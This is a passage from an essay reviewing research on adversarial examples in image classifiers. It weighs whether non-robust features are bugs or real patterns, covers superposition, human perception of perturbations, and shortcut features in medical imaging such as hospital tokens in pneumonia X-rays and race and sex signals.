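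Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable to an adversary when the data contain no faint predictive pattern. Each image is a square, all black or all white apart from slight random noise, and the task is to tell which. The pixel values for black and white are 2 apart, and a simple classifier can separate them perfectly even if an adversary shifts every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran gave 10% of the squares the wrong label and trained a ResNet18 network on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. An adversary could then flip its answer on almost any new square by changing the pixels by 0.01. The network had been robust after one pass through the training data, but fitting the mislabelled squares required its output to change sharply between nearly identical images.

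Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and reply that bugs and features both exist. Nakkiran's perturbations do not fool other networks, and other networks learn nothing from them. This fits the group's earlier finding that the better perturbations transfer between networks, the more a network can learn from them. The group adds that even the features may not be due to the data alone, since a pattern might predict the label but be learnable only by certain architectures.

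Their main claim still holds, but Nakkiran's attack, which succeeds 98.6% of the time, reveals almost nothing about how the network classifies ordinary photographs. Finding that a strange pattern can change a network's answer does not show that the pattern is needed to explain the network's ordinary answers.

### Whether the definition picks out anything in the photographs

Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. A feature is a function of the image, and its values on real photographs do not determine its values on altered ones. For example, a function could equal ear length on every real photograph but change sign whenever the pixels contain a tiny perturbation that no camera produces. This function predicts the label, and adding the perturbation flips its sign, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though the only predictive pattern it picks up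 in the photographs is ear length.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a less contrived construction that mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, the invented ear-length feature, which has a usefulness of 0.71, could be mixed with a faint speckle that has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is unrelated to species. Rescaling each to a variance of 1, adding them and rescaling the sum to a variance of 1 gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.5. An adversary who shifts the speckle by 0.2, or four standard deviations, lowers the mixture's average from 0.5 to about −2.3. The mixture is therefore useful and non-robust under the definition, although all its usefulness comes from the ears.

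Both objections show that the definition is too loose, and Engstrom and colleagues largely concede this. They answer that the fixed-target experiment is a stricter test than the definition. If ordinary networks relied on Goh's kind of mixture, an attack would flip only the speckle. The ears would still be paired with the wrong label throughout training, so a new network would fail on real photographs, but the one in the experiment did far better than guessing.

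The random-target experiment lacks this protection. In a separate comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh took ten provably robust features from a simple linear classifier and trained another classifier to use only those. Trained on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs, against 10% for guessing, so faint robust clues explain at least part of the original result. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches Ilyas and colleagues' score on restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share of the result than that comparison implies. With the fixed-target set, the same ten features gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing and therefore shows no sign of a leak.

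Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was in effect copying the old one through the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues agree that something like this happens, but point out that the old network must have learned something useful, because otherwise copying it would not have helped the new network classify photographs that neither had seen.

In a comment discussed by Engstrom and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed, without using attacks, that models can learn to classify images from only their high-frequency component. This component is the finest detail in an image and looks meaningless to people. It exists in a photograph before anyone trains a network, so it cannot be one network's bug. Photographs therefore contain predictive patterns that people overlook, although this does not establish that standard attacks exploit the same ones.

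### Patterns that only some training methods can use

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, set a harder test. A useful pattern might still be like a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a class. They argue that truly useful features, such as those people use, should also help networks that learn in other ways. They therefore compared ordinary supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that do not:

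- Contrastive training alters an image in two ways, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and teaches the network to give both versions similar representations.
- Masked-image training hides patches of an image and teaches the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds random noise to an image and teaches the network to remove it.

They first used supervised networks to extract one set of pictures with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They trained networks on each set by all four methods, fitted a simple classifier to the resulting representations, and tested it on real photographs. The relative usefulness of a set is the accuracy it gives, divided by the accuracy that the same method reaches with ordinary photographs. These are some of the results for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes:

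| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to a training method rather than real features. On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the four training methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples made for one supervised network usually fooled other supervised architectures, but rarely fooled a network of the same architecture trained by another method.

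The result is clear, but usefulness across training methods is a doubtful test of whether a pattern is real. A barcode identifies a product, even though someone could draw a convincing picture of the package without reading it. The three label-free methods have a similar problem with these pictures. Each non-robust CIFAR-10 picture is a randomly chosen photograph, unrelated to its label, plus a perturbation that moves it a total distance of at most 0.5. A masked-image network learns by filling in the photograph. If it ignored the perturbation, its squared error would rise by at most 0.25 across 3,072 colour values, or less than 0.0001 per value. Training therefore gives the network almost no reward for representing the perturbation, however well the perturbation predicts the label.

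The other methods also have their own non-robust features. Li and colleagues extracted noise-like patterns from a contrastive network, and contrastive training on these alone gave 60.0% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs. Supervised training on the same patterns gave 18.7%, and masked-image training gave 10.1%, which is no better than guessing. Patterns that can be used to classify most new photographs correctly must correspond to something in them. It therefore seems more likely that photographs contain many faint regularities, and that each method picks up different ones, than that each method creates its own artefacts.

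The divide between methods is not absolute either, because some of the failure to transfer comes from the details of the attack. A contrastive network classified 78.5% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% under an attack on the full contrastive objective, 33.2% when Li and colleagues simplified that objective, and 0.8% under an attack on the classification objective.

Li and colleagues' results make it harder to attribute vulnerability to the data alone. They took images that an adversarially trained network had filtered to contain only robust features, trained new networks on them, and then let an attacker change each colour value by 4/255. Robust accuracy was 3.5% after supervised training and 0.2% after contrastive training. Neither method produced a robust network even with fragile patterns removed from the images, so the way a network learns must also contribute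 to its vulnerability.

### Interference between stored features

Gorton and Lewis propose that the weakness lies in how a network stores its features. Under superposition, features have overlapping directions, so activating one also slightly activates others. When a layer reads feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where aⱼ is the feature's own activation, the sum runs over all the other features, and vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. The sum is the interference.

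Suppose a layer stores "floppy ears" along one direction, and 200 unrelated features, such as brickwork and lettering, each overlap with it by 0.1. An ordinary photograph might contain three of these at a full strength of 1. They add 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the reading for floppy ears. The network has learned to subtract 0.4 and turn anything negative into zero, so no false ears appear. An attacker instead raises all 200 features by only 0.05, without changing anything about the ears. Together they add 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, and after the subtraction the layer registers floppy ears at 0.6. The same attack can work again in the next layer, which receives the false ears as input.

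Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 units and is trained to reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions, varying the amount of superposition by making features rarer or more common. They then looked for the small input changes, 10% of the input's average size, that most damaged the reconstruction. Models that packed more features into each dimension were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped once, at the point where a model stores its features in opposite pairs.

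They also tested the reverse effect by training the toy models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and these models represented fewer features. In the pair they examined closely, average interference in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one. Some adversarially trained models were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters too.

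Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). In small artificial networks, they could calculate the most damaging perturbation from the overlaps between features, and actual attacks had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means identical). When a network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions that didn't overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

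Engstrom and colleagues treat an attack's ability to fool several networks as a sign that it exploits real features. Stevinson and colleagues found that this ability also depends on whether the networks arrange their directions alike. When they used artificial data whose features varied independently, each network learned a different arrangement, and attacks on one network fooled another 5% of the time. When the features were strongly correlated, all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and the rate rose to 98%. The data can therefore produce the same flaw in many networks, and an attack that fools all of them need not contain a pattern that predicts anything.

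The effect is weaker in realistic classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and measured how attacks aimed at one class changed the scores of others. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", much as predicted from the overlaps between class directions. When they forced the ten classes through two dimensions, the predicted and actual side effects had a correlation of 0.89, but accuracy on unattacked images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation only 0.16. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, could raise the correlation to 0.79 without a forced bottleneck. They claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but say they have not shown it to be necessary.

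### What the ResNet18 evidence can support

Nobody knows the true list of features in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure or adjust its superposition directly. Instead, they fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations from a given number of directions. Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another explanation.

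The account from Ilyas and colleagues, which the superposition account is meant to replace, also predicts the ResNet18 result. They hold that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features. If so, the network has fewer features to store and needs less superposition, which makes the autoencoder's task easier. The result therefore can't show which account is right.

Gorton and Lewis's second test is more specific to interference. If attacks work by slightly changing many features at once, an attacked image should activate more of the autoencoder's directions than a clean one. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 directions on average, and images from a strong multi-step attack activated 351. Images from a weaker one-step attack activated 128, almost the same as clean images. The increase under the strong attack fits the theory, but an unusual image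 might activate many directions for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis also do not report which features the extra directions represent.

The fixed-target experiment is the hardest result to explain by superposition. Suppose a perturbation towards "deer" consists of slight traces of many ordinary features, including antlers. In the fixed-target set, photographs of real deer are labelled "dog", so full-strength antlers appear under "dog" and only the traces appear under "deer". It is not obvious why a network trained on this set would then label real deer "deer". Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they do not test this. Until someone does, the experiment favours the view that attacks exploit, at least in part, a separate pattern in the photographs.

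### Unreadable perturbations and readable features

If superposition explains many attacks, a perturbation that looks like noise may consist of slight changes to hundreds of features, each of which a person could recognise at full strength. This would undercut the argument that explanation must fail without human priors. Interference is small on ordinary photographs, so a list of features such as ears, fur and snouts could faithfully explain most predictions about them. An explanation of a successful attack would be much longer, but it could still use familiar terms, listing the features that the perturbation strengthened and how much each added to the "floppy ears" feature.

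On this view, a feature's robustness also depends on how the network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues note that the same feature could be brittle in a network where it overlaps with the directions that matter for the decision, and robust in one where it doesn't. Researchers might then make a network more robust by rearranging its features, without replacing any with ones that people recognise.

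The evidence does not yet show that a real perturbation is a mixture of readable features. To show this, researchers would have to describe the extra directions the perturbation activates, make the same slight changes to those directions in a clean image, and check that the label flips. The descriptions would need care. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A readable description could therefore result from the autoencoder's method without showing what the network computes.

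### Whether people respond to the same perturbations

Testing perturbations on people is another way to separate bugs from features. The brain is built differently from these networks and learns differently, so a perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network should have no particular effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network an added first layer that blurs the picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Then 38 people viewed pictures, each for about a fifteenth of a second, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

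Participants made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals. To check whether the perturbations had simply degraded the pictures, the researchers also added each perturbation upside down to the same picture, which keeps its strength and texture but hardly affects networks. Participants were generally more accurate with the upside-down version. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the label targeted by the perturbation more than half the time for all three pairs of classes.

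These perturbations were large enough to notice, changing colour values by 32 to 40 levels out of 255. Elsayed and colleagues observed that some visibly altered edges and textures. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment of the same design in which the perturbation raised the error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points compared with its upside-down version. In a variant with unlimited viewing time, participants still mistook cats and dogs for each other 13.5% of the time, against 8.9% for the control. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations this strong may simply cover up useful parts of a picture.

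They therefore ran further experiments with much weaker perturbations and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette perturbed towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. The researchers asked which looked more like a cat in some blocks and more like a truck in others. Participants tended to choose the version that networks would choose, and their choice changed with the question, so they were not just picking the clearer picture. Even a change of two levels out of 255 had an effect, with participants agreeing with the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that strength, a network that had not been used to make the perturbations agreed with the attack 85.3% of the time.

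The effect is statistically reliable but amounts to only two extra choices in every hundred. It shows that human vision registers something in these perturbations, but not that a person could find the pattern or describe it. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistics of natural images, which would mean the patterns are not just a flaw in one network.

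A less interesting possibility is robust feature leakage. A perturbation towards "cat" may contain faint cat-like edges as well as patterns that only networks use, and participants may be responding to the edges. One of Veerabadran and colleagues' results is consistent with this, since participants who compared perturbations from two kinds of network tended to prefer the ones with stronger edges. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with perturbations from an adversarially trained network, which should contain mostly robust features, and checking whether these account for the whole effect.

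Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported a much larger effect, mostly with a different kind of image. Many of their images were abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, such as a golden blob it labels a bagel. They asked people to guess the network's label. When participants chose between that label and one picked at random from the other images' labels, they matched the network 74% of the time. With 48 options, 88% of participants did better than chance.

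Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the second figure exaggerates the agreement. A participant who matched the network on just two of 48 images counted as doing better than chance. Average agreement was much lower:

| Images | Options | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
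| Abstract patterns | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Slightly altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and rough shape. In a new experiment, they gave people four labels that all suited the picture. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were chosen at random. Guessing would give 25%. This is good evidence that people had been ruling out implausible labels and had little idea why the network chose the labels it did.

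The abstract patterns are also weak evidence about invisible features, because people can easily see their colours and shapes. The altered digits are closer to the usual attack, because each still looks like its original digit, and people's answers matched the network's only about five points more often than guessing would. Across these studies, the more closely an image resembles a standard adversarial example, the less people's answers agree with a network's.

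### Robust networks that still disagree with people

If networks differed from people mainly because they use imperceptible patterns, robust networks should classify images roughly as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the networks confidently labeled differently, for example as "golden retriever" and "lion". They produced 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

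Each network matched individual participants' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make two networks disagree. The average had to be close to 50% because the two networks in each pair gave opposite answers and every participant had to choose one of those answers, so the informative result is that no network did noticeably better than the others. By contrast, the majority answer of the other participants predicted an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

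Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures, which makes for a fairer comparison. These classifiers matched participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. Some of this gap may come from non-robust features that adversarial training failed to remove, since the four original networks still misclassified between 38% and 58% of images under a strong attack. But the generator could change whole shapes and textures, and adversarial training only guards against tiny perturbations. Classifiers may therefore also differ from people in how they use patterns people can see.

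## What makes a feature meaningful rather than a shortcut or an artefact

Whether a classifier should use a pattern does not depend only on whether people can see it. A ruler in a photograph of a mole is easy to see, but it is not a reason to diagnose cancer. Researchers who call a feature meaningful may mean any of five things: people can perceive it, people can name it, it predicts the label on held-out data, it keeps predicting the label when conditions change, or it reflects a cause of the label.

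The causal test, taken literally, would rule out much of what doctors look for, because a shadow on the lung is an effect of pneumonia, not a cause. A more useful test is whether the feature is linked to the label through the disease itself or only through the way the images were collected.

The tests give conflicting results on real features. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found that a network could recognise a hospital by the metal token its technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. The paper also discusses chest tubes, which often appear in X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung because doctors insert them to treat it. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a trained network that can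 tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. The fourth example below is the kind of faint pattern that Ilyas and colleagues isolated.

| Feature and label | People perceive it | People can name it | Predicts on held-out data | Predicts when conditions change | Causal link with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal token, for pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chest tube, for a collapsed lung | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not before treatment | Yes |
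| Retinal pattern, for sex | After training | Partly | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| Non-robust pattern, for "deer" | No | No | Yes | Not under attack | Unknown |

All four features pass the held-out test. The chest tube does well on nearly every other test too, but it would still be a poor basis for a diagnosis. A network that relied on it might work at every hospital with similar habits. As Zech and colleagues point out, though, it could miss patients in an emergency department, where doctors need the diagnosis before anyone has inserted a tube.

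### Shortcuts and changing conditions

The token is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but fails when conditions change. Hendrycks and Gilmer put non-robust features in the same category. Researchers who study distribution shift, a difference between the images a model trained on and those it later receives, already expected networks to learn superficial patterns. On this view, an adversarial attack is the worst shift that a small change to the image can produce.

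Their examples also show that a network that resists one shift may not resist others. The networks they described reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail. Adversarial training makes networks rely less on such detail, but it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Hendrycks and Gilmer concluded that this training biases networks towards different superficial patterns. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that networks should withstand much more than small pixel changes, and expected a wider range of changes to expose more non-robust features. So the fourth test, like robustness, depends on which changes someone has chosen.

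Texture became a standard example of a shortcut. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that ImageNet networks favour texture over shape, using mixed images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives their score as

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

where each N counts the pictures that a network labels by that cue. Against the human score of 0.96, an ordinary ResNet-50 network scores about 0.23, because 77% of the answers that match either cue match the texture.

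The score omits every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose a network labels 100 such pictures and gives 10 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 70 that fit neither. Its shape bias is 0.33, which looks like a preference for texture even though most of its answers fit neither cue. Something besides shape also affects the score. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that scores rose across 86 networks when researchers removed texture from the background and left the object unchanged.

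Newer tests find a weaker preference for texture over shape, or none. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measures ResNet-50's reliance on texture at 0.49 on a redesigned set of images, and finds that more accurate networks use both cues more. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppresses one kind of cue at a time and rejects the original finding. Its method does not test which cue a network follows when the two conflict, and a network might follow texture in a conflict but still do well on shape alone. The preference also depends on training, since networks trained on images that imitate the development of human vision rely more on shape.

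Texture would still be a meaningful feature even if a network strongly preferred it to shape. People can see and name an elephant's skin texture, and it is there because the animal is an elephant. It misleads a network mainly in images that researchers made to separate texture from shape, and calling it a shortcut assumes that "elephant" refers to an outline.

### Goodman's puzzle

Cameron Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* connects this dispute with an older problem about which patterns anyone should expect to continue. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but another green emerald seems to support only the first. Mentioning a time doesn't disqualify "grue", because someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen"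 (blue before t or green after it) could define green as "grue before t, but bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because their practices have long relied on it, which might be an accident of history.

W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped the preference. People find green things alike because noticing them helped their ancestors survive, which gives some reason to trust the human sense of similarity. Buckner replies that this reason is practical and provisional, because Quine had not shown that predicates that seem unnatural would fail, and he expected mature sciences to discard the everyday notion of similarity piece by piece.

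Networks did not inherit those preferences, so if a feature predicts new images well, the evolutionary argument is no reason to think it less real than floppy ears. People also did not evolve any special talent for predicting how proteins fold. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold may succeed partly by using patterns spread across a whole protein that people cannot grasp, and asks whether a science built on such patterns would count as progress.

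Some philosophers think inscrutable features cannot provide a successful explanation, because they regard a feeling of understanding as essential to one. Buckner replies that ease of understanding is one virtue among several, and that an inscrutable feature might make up for lacking it by being precise, factually accurate and consistent with background theory. This is a reasonable defence of using such features in science, but it does not help a patient or doctor who wants to know why a network reached its answer.

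One could also object that grue is a poor model for a classifier's features. Nobody can use emeralds found before t to tell whether emeralds are green or grue, but we can test whether the grain in a dog's fur still predicts "dog" with a new camera by trying the camera. The comparison with grue fits better when nobody has thought to test a change in conditions.

A more sceptical view goes back to Immanuel Kant, who worried that even shape and number might reflect how human minds process sensory input. If so, the features that people recognise may also depend on the observer. Many birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. Buckner considers these contrasts real, since they may explain why a mating display works.

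### Useful artefacts

However, a pattern can predict well without being a property of the object. Buckner thinks that dividing patterns into signal and noise leaves out artefacts, which carry useful information but whose form depends partly on how the data was recorded or processed. For example, a lens flare helps locate the sun, but its shape depends on the camera's lens and matches nothing in the scene.

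A mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers can approximate a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 by adding waves:

(4/π)(sin x + ⅓ sin 3x + ⅕ sin 5x + …)

Just after the jump, the sum of the waves overshoots the signal and peaks at about 1.18. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump but never removes it. The peak therefore works very well for finding where the signal jumps, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how high the signal goes.

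Buckner proposes three ways to tell artefacts from discoveries:

- Researchers could trace each kind of feature to the design choices that produce it. They have already done this for the checkerboard patterns in some generated images, which come from the size of the steps an operation takes across the picture.
- They could look for the same feature with very different learning methods. If it keeps appearing, it is less likely to be a quirk of one method.
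- They could intervene on the feature. Flickering sunlight in one German forest regularly gave Buckner a migraine aura, so the aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed a single tree.

Experiments by Li and colleagues and by Stevinson and colleagues complicate the comparison of methods. A method may not need to learn a real pattern, and many networks can share a flaw, so agreement between methods is some evidence that a pattern is real, and disagreement is weak evidence that it isn't.

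The intervention test also needs care, because editing the ears or the grain in a photograph changes only the image, not the dog. Photographing the same dog with two cameras would be more informative, since it would show whether the grain comes from the fur or the sensor. Buckner accepts that requiring successful intervention may be too strict, and that in some sciences a pattern that holds across many situations is enough.

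### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Medical images are useful for comparing the tests because hospitals differ, and researchers can test a network trained at one hospital on images from another. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new patients from both places and on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

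The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Networks trained at only one hospital did about as well on that hospital's patients, scoring 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH.

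To test this explanation, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how they divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on held-out patients from the same hospitals. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. In the original comparison, the network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the networks trained on just one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the shortcut inflated the test score than that it made diagnosis worse elsewhere.

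*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* later reported a larger drop, with detectors losing half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

A network restricted to the signs that radiologists look for could not have used which hospital an X-ray came from, unless those signs themselves carried information about the hospital. Covering the token would have helped much less, because in an average NIH X-ray about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* found that networks still learned to exploit the source of the data when the images were cropped to the lungs.

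Restricting the image can also remove useful information. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained disease classifiers on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another. Blanking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC on the second collection from 0.742 to 0.696, while cropping to a rectangle around the lungs gave 0.738. The difference may come from both what the mask hides and its sharp edges, which a network can use as a new shortcut. A network limited to the expected region can therefore still use unexpected features.

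### Race in X-rays

Unlike the hospital token, the patterns that reveal a patient's race remain predictive when the hospital changes. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they cannot see in an X-ray. Networks trained on one large collection of chest X-rays and tested on another had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98.

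Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what the networks were using, but could not isolate any feature that explained their performance. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. In most cases, a network that saw only one-ninth of the image did almost as well as one that saw all of it. The networks also still performed well without the image's coarse structure, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray.

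This pattern predicts race on held-out data and in new hospitals, though people can neither see nor name it, but that stability does not make it anatomical. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, and social differences can affect how and where staff take an X-ray. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces part of the signal to such technical choices, and reports that reducing their influence also reduced the bias towards missing disease in underserved patients. Sutariya and Petersen report that Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, could identify race from only the number of pixels in each shade of grey, a count that discards the anatomy. At least some of the signal therefore looks like an artefact, in Buckner's sense, that many hospitals share.

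A network can encode race without using it to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that networks trained on a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ImageNet. This suggests that the disease networks had learned little or no racial shortcut. But in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 3,456 networks and found that, for several diseases, the more strongly a network encoded patients' demographic group, the more its error rates differed between groups. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation for race was 0.71.

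The correlation alone does not prove that the networks used race, since something else about training could affect both quantities. Training networks to erase demographic information provides better evidence. Of the methods Yang and colleagues compared, this gave the smallest average differences between groups at new hospitals. Choosing the network that looked fairest at the original hospital worked less well. In five of 16 combinations of disease and group, networks that were fairer there were less fair at other hospitals.

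Restriction would help here, but nobody can exclude an unidentified feature by name. Masking and cropping are cruder tools. In Sutariya and Petersen's tests on the second collection, the AUC for reading race from the disease classifiers' representations fell from 0.623 to 0.566 with masking and 0.593 with cropping. These figures are lower than those of Gichoya and colleagues because the networks had learned to detect diseases, not race. Masking hid the most racial information, but the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups barely changed, from 0.078 to 0.079, while cropping reduced it to 0.068.

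Erasing a demographic feature completely can also be a mistake. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex, which is a causal factor in breast cancer. They recommend that a network's reliance on such a feature match the feature's true causal effect, which requires knowing that effect.

### Sex in retinal photographs

Before 2017, ophthalmologists did not think a retinal photograph revealed a person's sex. Poplin and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and reported an AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex in each of two validation groups, with 12,026 and 999 patients. These patients were not in the training data, but both groups came from the same two sources, a British research study and an American eye-screening service. The result is therefore strong evidence that the networks can predict sex for new patients from those sources, and weaker evidence that they can do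 so under new conditions.

Later tests found a real but less stable signal. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.93 using software that requires no programming. Accuracy was 86.5% on the British study and 78.6% on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital. In the hospital group, the network identified sex correctly in 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision, and in 69.4% of eyes with disease there. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed clinical population.

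The drop with disease suggests that the network was using the eye's anatomy, because a camera artefact should not depend on the health of the fovea. Heatmaps are less helpful. The heatmaps from Poplin and colleagues mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they came from smaller networks trained separately for the purpose. They therefore show which regions a network can use, but not necessarily which ones the best-performing network used.

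People have since named some of the differences. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier findings that women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities, a more oval optic disc, and one artery closer to the fovea. A simple model using measurements of this kind had an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults, well below the network's 0.97. This gap exaggerates how much the named features miss, because the simple model was trained on about 100 photographs and the network on more than 1.7 million.

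In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to find new retinal features that distinguish the sexes, then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people without expertise. After training, their performance improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. This is closer to interpreting an image classifier than the grandmasters' lessons from AlphaZero were, because the difficulty lay in seeing the pattern.

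A classifier restricted in 2017 to features that ophthalmologists expected would have missed that retinal photographs reveal a patient's sex. This would have mattered little in practice, since doctors can ask patients their sex, but a classifier without that restriction might find signs that matter more. Poplin and colleagues used retinal photographs alone to predict heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events within five years, with an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator. The validation data included only 150 such events, so either method could be better.

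## Whether models closer to human perception have features people understand better

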